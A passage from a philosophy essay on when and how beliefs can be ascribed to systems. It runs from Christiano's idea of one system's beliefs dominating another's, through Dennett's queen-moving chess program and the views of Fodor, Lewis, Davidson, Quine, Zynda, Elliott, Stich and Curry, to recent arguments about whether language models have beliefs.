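Each entry is the probability that both propositions are true. The determinant of this table is *q*(*p* − *q*)(1 − *p*). The three factors add to 1, so their product is largest when each is 1/3, which makes *q* 1/3 and *p* 2/3. The program outputs 2/3 as the probability that the market will rise. It has also assigned a credence of 1/3 to a rate cut, which nobody asked about.

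This answer is sensible because it treats the three possibilities (a rise with a cut, a rise without one, and no rise) as equally likely. But the program's record on the market can't confirm its belief about the cut. If the market rose on two-thirds of such occasions, the bank might still have cut rates on half of them. A system that only copied the corner entry would be as accurate as the program about the market but could be much less accurate about the bank.

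To dominate the program, *A* has to work out what the other entries mean and how far to trust them. There is an argument for expecting tables like this one to contain accurate beliefs, but Christiano didn't think *A* could depend on finding it, because the argument could be much harder to find than the program. A version that people could understand might be much longer than the program, and he doubted that every good way of reasoning has an understandable argument in its favour.

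*A* would therefore have to learn from the program's success by searching for bridging hypotheses and assuming that the simplest explanation of the forecasts is the correct mapping from rows to propositions. There is no guarantee that this would work for a real table, which might have hundreds of rows.

People can have reasons to trust a program besides its track record. They trust an automated mathematician they have hardly tested if its proofs pass a proof checker. Similarly, if one program designs another, a system that understands the designer's reasons for expecting the new program to work can adopt those reasons. Christiano was more optimistic about these cases than about programs whose only support is that they have worked so far.

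### What the observer knows

One reader of the post asked what happens if *X* is a random number that only the observer has thought of. She knows that it is 7, no other system does, and the equation fails. Christiano agreed that E1 has to know every particular fact that the observer knows, and said that it would be nice to relax this requirement. The reader had suggested a weaker condition, that once the observer knows E1[*X*], learning more about the two tables should not change what she expects:

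E[*X* | E1[*X*]] = E[*X* | E1[*X*], Φ(E1, E2)].

Christiano replied with a counterexample. Suppose two quantities, *Z*(0) and *Z*(1), are hard to estimate, and both sets of beliefs include their true values, 0 and 1. The observer doesn't know these values, but she has privately chosen the second quantity, so *X* is *Z*(1). E1 doesn't include her choice, so its expectation of *X* is 0.5. If she then learns that E2 lists *Z*(1) as 1, she knows that *X* is 1. This changes her expectation, so the weaker condition fails as well.

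Whether a system is universal therefore depends on who is assessing it. Christiano might consider a debate universal if he judged it himself, but not if somebody else did, unless he thought this person knew everything he knows. Engineers could likewise have good reason to trust their company's system when its users don't. Christiano thought this was no worse than the usual situation with a company's products.

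Evaluating a system from a deliberately limited point of view might help, but the reader has no apparent reason to trust such a view over their own. Christiano asked the reader to imagine being convinced that someone who knew little chemistry would expect good results from an AI system. He thought the reader should be fairly happy with that, even though the system might cause a chemical disaster that a chemist would have foreseen. He also said a good definition shouldn't lead to such a roundabout conclusion. He hoped a better one would define justified belief directly, but noted that philosophers had worked on similar problems for a long time without enough progress.

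An observer can also be wrong, which is more serious than being ignorant. If she trusts an astrologer completely, the astrologer's beliefs about tomorrow's weather may dominate a meteorologist's from her point of view. Dominance gives her good reason to rely on a system only if her judgements about whom to trust are sound, much as Lewis's principle of charity is only as good as the opinions of whoever applies it.

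Another reader objected that inferring an agent's beliefs from its behavior runs into the same problem as inferring its preferences. An irrational agent could have almost any beliefs or preferences, so interpreters would be prescribing beliefs instead of discovering them. Christiano's answer to a different question in the same discussion also applies here. He did not assume there was a fact about which beliefs a system has, so he only had to say which ways of ascribing them are reasonable.

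This answer works well for mirror-image readings. Anyone who knows how the thermostat works can translate "believes it is too cold" into "believes it is too hot" and back, so a system that dominates one reading dominates the other. The remaining difficulty is deciding which procedures count as "reasonable". If the term covers procedures that perform difficult computation themselves, such as running a strong chess engine on a program's output, no system only slightly more powerful than the program could dominate all the results. If it excludes too many procedures, a program could act on information that no reasonable procedure would count as one of its beliefs, and a system could meet the definition while lacking that information.

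## Whether there is a fact about what a system believes

Unlike Christiano, many philosophers assume that there is a fact about which beliefs a system has, or at least that some ascriptions are right and their rivals wrong. In a 1970s review of a book by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, Dennett told a story that is a good test of their views. A designer of chess programs criticised a rival program by saying that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful, because the program's opponents could usually count on chasing its queen around the board. The program contained explicit representations at many levels, but none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

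Dennett didn't say what produced the habit. Suppose the program scores a position higher the more moves its own pieces could make next. After both sides have advanced the king's pawn two squares, White's queen has four possible moves, and moving it to h5 would give it thirteen. Moving a knight to f3, as most good players would, raises the knight's possible moves only from three to five. The program therefore brings out its queen. One interpreter says it believes that the queen should come out early, and another says it believes only that its pieces should have plenty of moves. Both have read all the code, so more facts about the program won't settle the matter unless they agree on what makes it correct to attribute a belief.

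### A sentence inside the machine

Fodor held that to believe something is to stand in a computational relation to an internal representation with that content. Roughly, the machine contains a sentence in its own code, treats it as true, and behaves as it does partly because the sentence is there. This explains how beliefs can cause behaviour. A habit of bringing out the queen can't cause the queen moves, because it consists of them, but a stored representation can. It also explains how beliefs combine. A program that stores "the queen is under attack" and "if a piece is under attack, consider moving it" can combine the two because both contain "is under attack".

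Dennett meant the story as a counterexample to this view. Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that a machine must represent the data it works on but need not represent the rules it follows, since engineers can build a rule into how the machine operates. In Dennett's program, thinking about when to bring out the queen is never a step in the computation, so Fodor's theory doesn't require a representation of it. The program does compute with the positions it compares, so Fodor could ascribe to it beliefs about where the pieces stand and how many moves they have. He would treat the designer's remark as a convenient description of the results.

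This answer depends on a theory of what gives an internal state its content. Chalmers notes that most such theories appeal to the information a state carries, how the system uses it, or increasingly both. Theories based on information work well for perception but less well for concepts such as democracy, and theories based on use often leave the content indeterminate. The content of the program's score is also unclear. The score rises when the pieces have more moves, and the program uses it to choose a position. It could represent the number of available moves, in which case it is always right, or how good the position is, in which case it is often wrong.

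On the most popular theories, the content of a system's states also depends on its surroundings. If engineers connected a chess program to a simulated battle whose units moved like chess pieces, its states might be about tanks rather than chess pieces. Chalmers suggests that interpreters could either include facts about the environment or use a narrower kind of content that depends only on what is inside the system.

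### Solving for Karl

In Lewis's problem of radical interpretation, the interpreter knows every physical fact about Karl and has to "solve for the rest". A solution would list what Karl believes and wants, to what degree and when, in both his language and ours. Lewis didn't require these beliefs to be stored as sentences inside Karl. Chalmers contrasts Lewis's version with Davidson's, in which the interpreter has only facts about behaviour. For AI systems, Chalmers proposes a version that starts from the algorithm, its current states and any relevant facts about the environment.

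Chalmers would like researchers to build a system that logs another system's attitudes as they occur. His sample log, from a chess game, records the goal of winning, then a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. A log of the program's active judgements would probably not include "I should get my queen out early", because the program never makes that judgement. But Chalmers also recognises dispositional beliefs, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. The belief about the queen might be one of these, although dispositional beliefs usually become active at some point and this one never does.

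Lewis expected constraints on interpretation to decide such cases. The beliefs and desires ascribed to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does, and charity requires them to be the ones his evidence would lead him to. Suppose the program learned to bring its queen out early from thousands of games against weak players who didn't know how to attack an exposed queen. Anyone with that evidence might have concluded that the queen should come out early, so charity supports the designer's remark. If a programmer instead wrote the scoring rule into the code, the program had no evidence about queens, and the remark ascribes a belief it had no reason to adopt. Two programs could therefore play identically but have different beliefs because of their histories.

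Lewis accepted that if no interpretation satisfied all the constraints, several might come equally close. But he denied that two perfect solutions could disagree about Karl's beliefs. If someone proved that the known constraints allowed this, he said, it would show only that nobody had found all the constraints yet. He called this a credo, and it is hard to see what could count against it. The uniform and cautious readings of the coin counter look like two perfect solutions, and nobody has named a constraint that would choose between them. Lewis could reply that a counter is too simple to have beliefs at all, but then he would have to explain how complex a system must be before the choice has a correct answer.

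### Rabbits and thermometers

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that, for translation, no further constraint exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* separates his argument "from below", about what words refer to, from his argument "from above", about translation as a whole. In Quine's best-known example, people say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. A linguist could translate this as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit part", and keep either translation by adjusting how to translate words such as "same" and "another". The argument from above is that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still conflict. Quine meant that there is no fact about which manual is correct, rather than a fact that nobody can discover.

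An interpreter can treat the chess program in the same way. Wherever one interpreter finds a belief about the queen, another can find a belief about the square the queen stands on. "The queen has moved" becomes "the square with the queen on it has changed", and so on for every other belief. Both sets of beliefs lead to the same moves and fit the same internal states.

Davidson accepted that interpretation is indeterminate, but he didn't conclude that beliefs are unreal. He compared interpretation to measurement. 20 °C and 68 °F are the same temperature. The temperature is real, but some features of the numbers belong only to the scale. For example, 20 is twice 10, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, so a room at 20 °C is not twice as hot as one at 10 °C. In Davidson's example from decision theory, if the numbers 1, 2 and 3 show how much someone values three outcomes, then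 −17, −2 and 13 show it equally well, because both sets put the middle outcome halfway between the others.

Davidson wouldn't have ascribed beliefs to a chess program any more than to a thermostat, but his comparison of interpretations to measurement scales is still useful. The beliefs about queens convert into beliefs about squares and back without loss, so the two interpreters are using different scales. No such conversion connects "the queen should come out early" with "my pieces should have plenty of moves". If the queen has five possible moves on its home square but would have only three on any square it could reach, the two beliefs favour different moves. The comparison therefore shows that some, but not all, apparent disagreements between interpreters are only differences of scale.

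### The same choice from different credences

Measurement also causes trouble for people who infer credences from choices. The theorems that represent an agent's preferences by probabilities and utilities treat the agent as maximising expected utility. To find expected utility, one multiplies the value of each possible result by its credence and adds up the products. In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, Lyle Zynda (2000) pointed out that other beliefs, combined with another decision rule, explain the same preferences. He replaced each credence *p* with

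*b* = 9*p* + 1,

and replaced expected utility with the sum, over the possible circumstances, of

*b* × *u* − *u*,

where *u* is the value of the result in each circumstance. Since (9*p* + 1)*u* − *u* is 9*pu*, the new total is always nine times the expected utility. The two rules therefore rank every set of options in the same order.

Suppose the chess program is choosing between a queen move and a knight move. It has a credence of 0.7 that its opponent will overlook the best reply to the queen move, and 0.3 that the opponent will find it. Zynda's formula turns these into 7.3 and 3.7.

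| Move | Value if the opponent overlooks the reply | Value if the opponent finds it | Expected utility | Total under Zynda's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 4 | −6 | 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0 | (29.2 − 4) + (−22.2 + 6) = 9.0 |
| Knight | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | (5.84 − 0.8) + (2.96 − 0.8) = 7.2 |

The queen move wins under both rules. The new beliefs need the new rule, because if the program multiplied them by the values and added the results, the knight move would win by 8.8 to 7.0. The new beliefs also break the laws of probability, since a certainty gets 10, an impossibility gets 1, and the two beliefs in this example add up to 11. An agent's preferences therefore don't show that its degrees of belief are probabilities unless we already assume that it maximises expected utility.

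One response is to count as real only what all such representations have in common. Zynda thought this would leave little more than an ordering, for example that the program is more confident that its opponent will overlook the reply than find it. Edward Elliott objects in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* that this confuses a belief with the numbers that represent it. For example, we could write lengths of 2 metres and 3 metres as 10² and 10³, and multiply them to get the length of two rods laid end to end. This changes no fact about the rods, and adding lengths in metres still makes sense. Elliott regards 9*p* + 1 as another notation for the same credences, as long as the decision rule changes to match.

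Elliott also considers agents whose values depend on the circumstances. We could say that the chess program gives both replies a credence of 0.5, but cares more about results when its opponent overlooks the reply. If we multiply its values by 1.4 in that case and by 0.6 otherwise, the queen move is worth 5.6 or −3.6, and the knight move is worth 1.12 or 0.48. The expected utilities are still 1.0 and 0.8. The two interpretations differ in more than notation, even in how they order the program's credences, because on one it expects its opponent to make a mistake and on the other it considers both replies equally likely.

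If beliefs are only a way of summarising preferences, the two interpretations don't differ, because they summarise the same preferences. Elliott thinks that credences exist independently of preferences and help to cause them, so there is something besides preferences to investigate. A programmer could show the program a record of its opponent making careless replies and see whether some internal quantity rises from 0.7, or from 0.5. This might settle which interpretation is right, but only if we assume that credences respond to evidence in a way that values don't.

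### Centres of gravity and lost socks

Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Taking a chair apart wouldn't reveal its centre of gravity, yet the chair tips over once that point is no longer above its base. Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are useful fictions, because the Earth pulls on every part of the Moon and not on a single point. Fred Dretske objected that they are perfectly real. Dennett replied by defining his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost. It is as precisely defined as a centre of gravity and exists in whatever sense abstract points exist, but no science has any use for it. He thought centres of gravity deserve to be called real because they help describe real forces.

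He called his position mild realism and placed it between Davidson's "regular strength" realism and the view of Richard Rorty, for whom the pattern depends entirely on the observer. Fodor was at one end of the scale and Paul Churchland, who denies that there are beliefs, at the other. The mild realist says that the designer's remark about the queen is true because it describes a pattern in the moves that any opponent can exploit, whether or not it appears in the code. The interpretation about having plenty of moves also describes a real pattern, but it takes more effort to apply and gives fewer wrong predictions. As with Brown's and Jones's interpretations of Ella, no deeper fact would decide between the two if they did equally well overall.

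An instrumentalist goes further and says that the remark is only good advice. Dennett sometimes wrote this way. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his sketch of a consensus among interpreters of the mind that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs, but talk of them is "practically indispensable". This view suits the chess program because an opponent can act on the designer's advice without waiting for anyone to examine the code, and nothing in the code would be a reason to stop. An instrumentalist also doesn't have to decide which of two equally useful interpretations is true, because both are offered only as advice.

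In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (1981, reprinted in his collected papers in 2011), the philosopher Stephen Stich explains why Dennett was attracted to the view that ascribing a belief makes no claim about internal workings. Dennett wanted to protect the idea that people are responsible for what they do, which requires that they have beliefs. If believing snow is white meant having a certain type of brain state, or running a certain type of program, psychologists might discover that no such type is common to everyone who seems to have the belief. We would then have to conclude that these people don't share it after all. Such a discovery could not refute an ascription that makes no claim about internal workings.

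### Stich's wrong change

Stich thought that Dennett gave up too much for this safety. Dennett's interpreter begins by assuming perfect rationality, but real people forget things and make mistakes in arithmetic. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little in change, Stich assumes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that he is cheating or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents. An astronaut who sends a spacecraft into a spin may have seen the nearby asteroid and forgotten to allow for its gravity. Everyone understands these explanations, but they couldn't be true of a perfectly rational agent.

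People also consider degrees of rationality when they assign blame. In one of Stich's examples, Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to stop an operation that leads to an explosion. His data logically implied danger, but the theorem needed to show this was proved only six months after the accident, so he has a good excuse. Otto had to memorise the instruction to evacuate the building if a red light flashed. If he says he remembered the instruction and saw the light, but it never occurred to him to order an evacuation, nobody will excuse him. Both men failed to draw a conclusion from what they believed, but we judge them differently because we can more easily imagine making Oscar's mistake.

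Dennett's own example of a chess program illustrates the difficulty. The program's designer remarks that it thinks it should get its queen out early. It ought to believe that it should keep its queen back in the opening, because an opponent can gain time by attacking it. The remark is informative precisely because it ascribes a belief that the program ought not to have. Dennett can reply that interpreters start by assuming ideal rationality and revise that assumption when a system falls short of it. But then the evidence for this belief comes from the program's games, and the assumption of rationality is of little use in identifying it.

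Dennett also suggested that natural selection would make living things fairly close to ideally rational. Stich answered that selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill once and then treats every similar food as poisonous will have many false beliefs, but it may do very well where other food is plentiful. Stich still thought much of what Dennett said was close to the truth, and proposed keeping the idea of an intentional system but dropping the instrumentalism and the assumption of perfect rationality.

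### Beliefs and colours

Perhaps the interpreters of the chess program are talking about different things. In *How Beliefs Are Like Colors*, Devin Curry (2018) distinguishes the beliefs people ascribe to one another in everyday life from the cognitive states that some scientists also call beliefs. Someone has a belief in the everyday sense if they are disposed to act, react, think and feel in a pattern that somebody identifies with taking the world to be a certain way. Curry compares such beliefs to colours, which on one theory depend on a relation between surfaces and those who see them. A psychologist who finds no matching state in the brain hasn't refuted the everyday ascription, just as a physicist who describes the light a tomato reflects hasn't refuted the claim that it is red.

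On this view the designer and the programmer can both be right. The program thinks it should get its queen out early, in the sense of "thinks" that matters to an opponent but not in the sense that matters to someone debugging it. Curry's definition fits people and cats better than it fits a program that only chooses moves and doesn't react or feel. Chalmers reaches a similar position without relying on a pattern of life. He thinks that one thing usually has several explanations, and that several notions are called belief. An argument about which of them is *really* belief will be at least partly about words.

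A pluralist can make any disagreement disappear by inventing another sense of "belief". To prevent this, pluralists have to say what follows from a belief in each sense, so that an ascription can still be wrong. If a belief in the designer's sense implies nothing about what the program will do with its queen, an opponent can't use the remark to predict its play.

### Where the answers differ

The table shows what each view implies about two systems that behave alike, about belief ascriptions at different levels of description, and about whether an ascription's success is a guide to its truth.

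| View | Does internal structure matter when behaviour is the same? | Can true ascriptions at different levels conflict? | Is usefulness evidence of truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fodor's realism | Yes | No, since the internal states decide between them | Some, but a useful ascription may be loose talk |
| Lewis | Yes, because the interpreter uses all the physical facts | No, since they all belong to one solution | Yes, but the other constraints count too |
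| Davidson | No, because the interpreter uses only behaviour | No, if a conversion connects them | Yes, if the whole interpretation is rational |
| Dennett's mild realism | Only if it helps to predict behaviour | Rivals can differ with no fact to decide between them | Yes, reliable prediction is what makes them true |
| Instrumentalism | No | No, since neither is strictly true | No, usefulness is all there is |
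| Pluralism | For some kinds of belief | No, if they concern different kinds of belief | For the everyday kind |

Dennett illustrated the dispute about internal structure with two robots, which Stich discusses at length. One robot, Ruth, has internal processes that closely match those of a human, Mary. The other, Sally, produces the same actions by a quite different method. Dennett thought that, from the intentional stance, all three have the same beliefs. We can similarly imagine a second chess program that contains the explicit rule "get the queen out early" and enough exceptions to make the same move as the original in every position. Fodor would say that only this second program might have the belief, while Dennett would ascribe it to both or to neither.

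In practice the choice is rarely so stark, because systems that work differently usually behave differently in some situations. Dennett admitted that Sally's delays and errors might not match Mary's. If someone enlarged the chessboard, a program that counts moves would probably adapt, while one with a long list of exceptions might fail. A mild realist can count this as a difference in belief too. The views diverge only over systems that would behave alike in every possible situation, and behavioural experiments cannot settle those cases.

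Levels of description can conflict, as they do in the position where the queen has five moves on its home square and three elsewhere. Someone who says that the program always wants its queen out early makes a false prediction here, while someone who says that it *usually* does can accept this move and everything in the code. Two ascriptions conflict if they have incompatible consequences for the same move, even if they use different vocabularies. A false prediction counts against an ascription even when the ascription is a higher-level description.

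The designer's success in predicting the program is good evidence that it habitually brings its queen out early, but poor evidence of why. An opponent can chase the queen equally well whether the program has a rule about queens, counts available moves, or learned from weak opponents. For the same reason, an instrumentalist can explain the success only by going back to the code. This seems to favour Dennett over the instrumentalist on whether the pattern is real, and Fodor over Dennett on what produces it.

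### What this means for language models

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide the question in a similar way. They first ask whether language models have internal states that represent the world, and test those states against five conditions from rival theories: the states should carry information, affect what the system does, support familiar kinds of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection such as training. They conclude that the models meet all five conditions and so have robust internal representations.

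They think that belief and desire also require stable dispositions to act. A language model by itself only produces text, and that text may be too unstable to be best explained as the pursuit of a goal. They found its behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. A model connected to software tools can also edit files and run programs, which weakens the first worry, but it may still be unstable. They also mention, but do not pursue, the possibility that language models are so unlike other minds that there is no determinate fact about how our present concepts apply to them.

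The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a belief must be able to change in response to strong evidence against it. This raises an objection to attributing beliefs to a model, because its weights stay fixed once training ends. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model adapts to evidence within a conversation, so the states active there could be beliefs even if nothing stored in the weights is.

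In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) start from behaviour. They write that, for interpretationists, an explanation in terms of beliefs must be accurate, widely applicable and easy to use. If someone tells a language model that Lu is a professor of French history, the model may write that Lu reads French and holds office hours. One could explain this from the model's weights and training data, but it is far easier to say that the model believes Lu is a professor and knows what professors do.

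Internal structure can matter by this standard, because an account of it may be the better explanation. Lederman and Mahowald give the example of ELIZA, an early chatbot. Even if it convinced someone for an hour that it had beliefs, describing it as a lookup table would predict its mistakes better, so on their account it would have no beliefs. They don't expect research on how language models work internally to rule out beliefs in the same way, since its explanations are likely to be as unwieldy as those of neuroscience. But they would also deny beliefs to a model that gave wildly inconsistent answers to every question.

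Lederman and Mahowald also offer an argument that doesn't begin with prediction. Some people think language models are like libraries, which pass on what others have written, and Lederman and Mahowald show how even new sentences could inherit their meaning from human writing. But when they asked a model for a story with a new name for a historical figure, it called Robespierre "Marion Starlight". Nobody had used that name for him before, so it couldn't have inherited its reference. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires intending to refer to someone with it, and the case is easy to explain if the model has intentions. They count this as some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions as interpretationists understand them, which doesn't require the models to be conscious or even very intelligent. Someone who rejects interpretationism can reply that the name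 refers only because of the people who read it. Lederman and Mahowald consider this the most promising reply, but a simple version of it implies that words the wind happened to write in sand would also have meaning.

Chalmers sets aside whether language models have minds by proposing a broader class of attitudes that even a thermostat can have. If a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, he thinks this suggests a false belief, but if its answer changes with the prompt, it seems to make different judgements at different times.

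Suppose a language model tells everyone who asks that the queen should stay at home in the opening, but brings its own queen out early whenever it plays. Under Chalmers's rule for answers, the model would have a true belief about openings, while under the designer's remark it would have the opposite belief. Lederman and Mahowald's three criteria would favour whichever ascription explained more of what the model does, and might favour both if one were limited to giving advice and the other to playing. Researchers who share Fodor's view would look for a state that produces the advice and check whether it also influences the moves. If it didn't, they could say that the model believes its advice but doesn't use it at the board, or that it has separate beliefs for talking and for playing. Further interventions would help them choose only if those two descriptions predicted different results.
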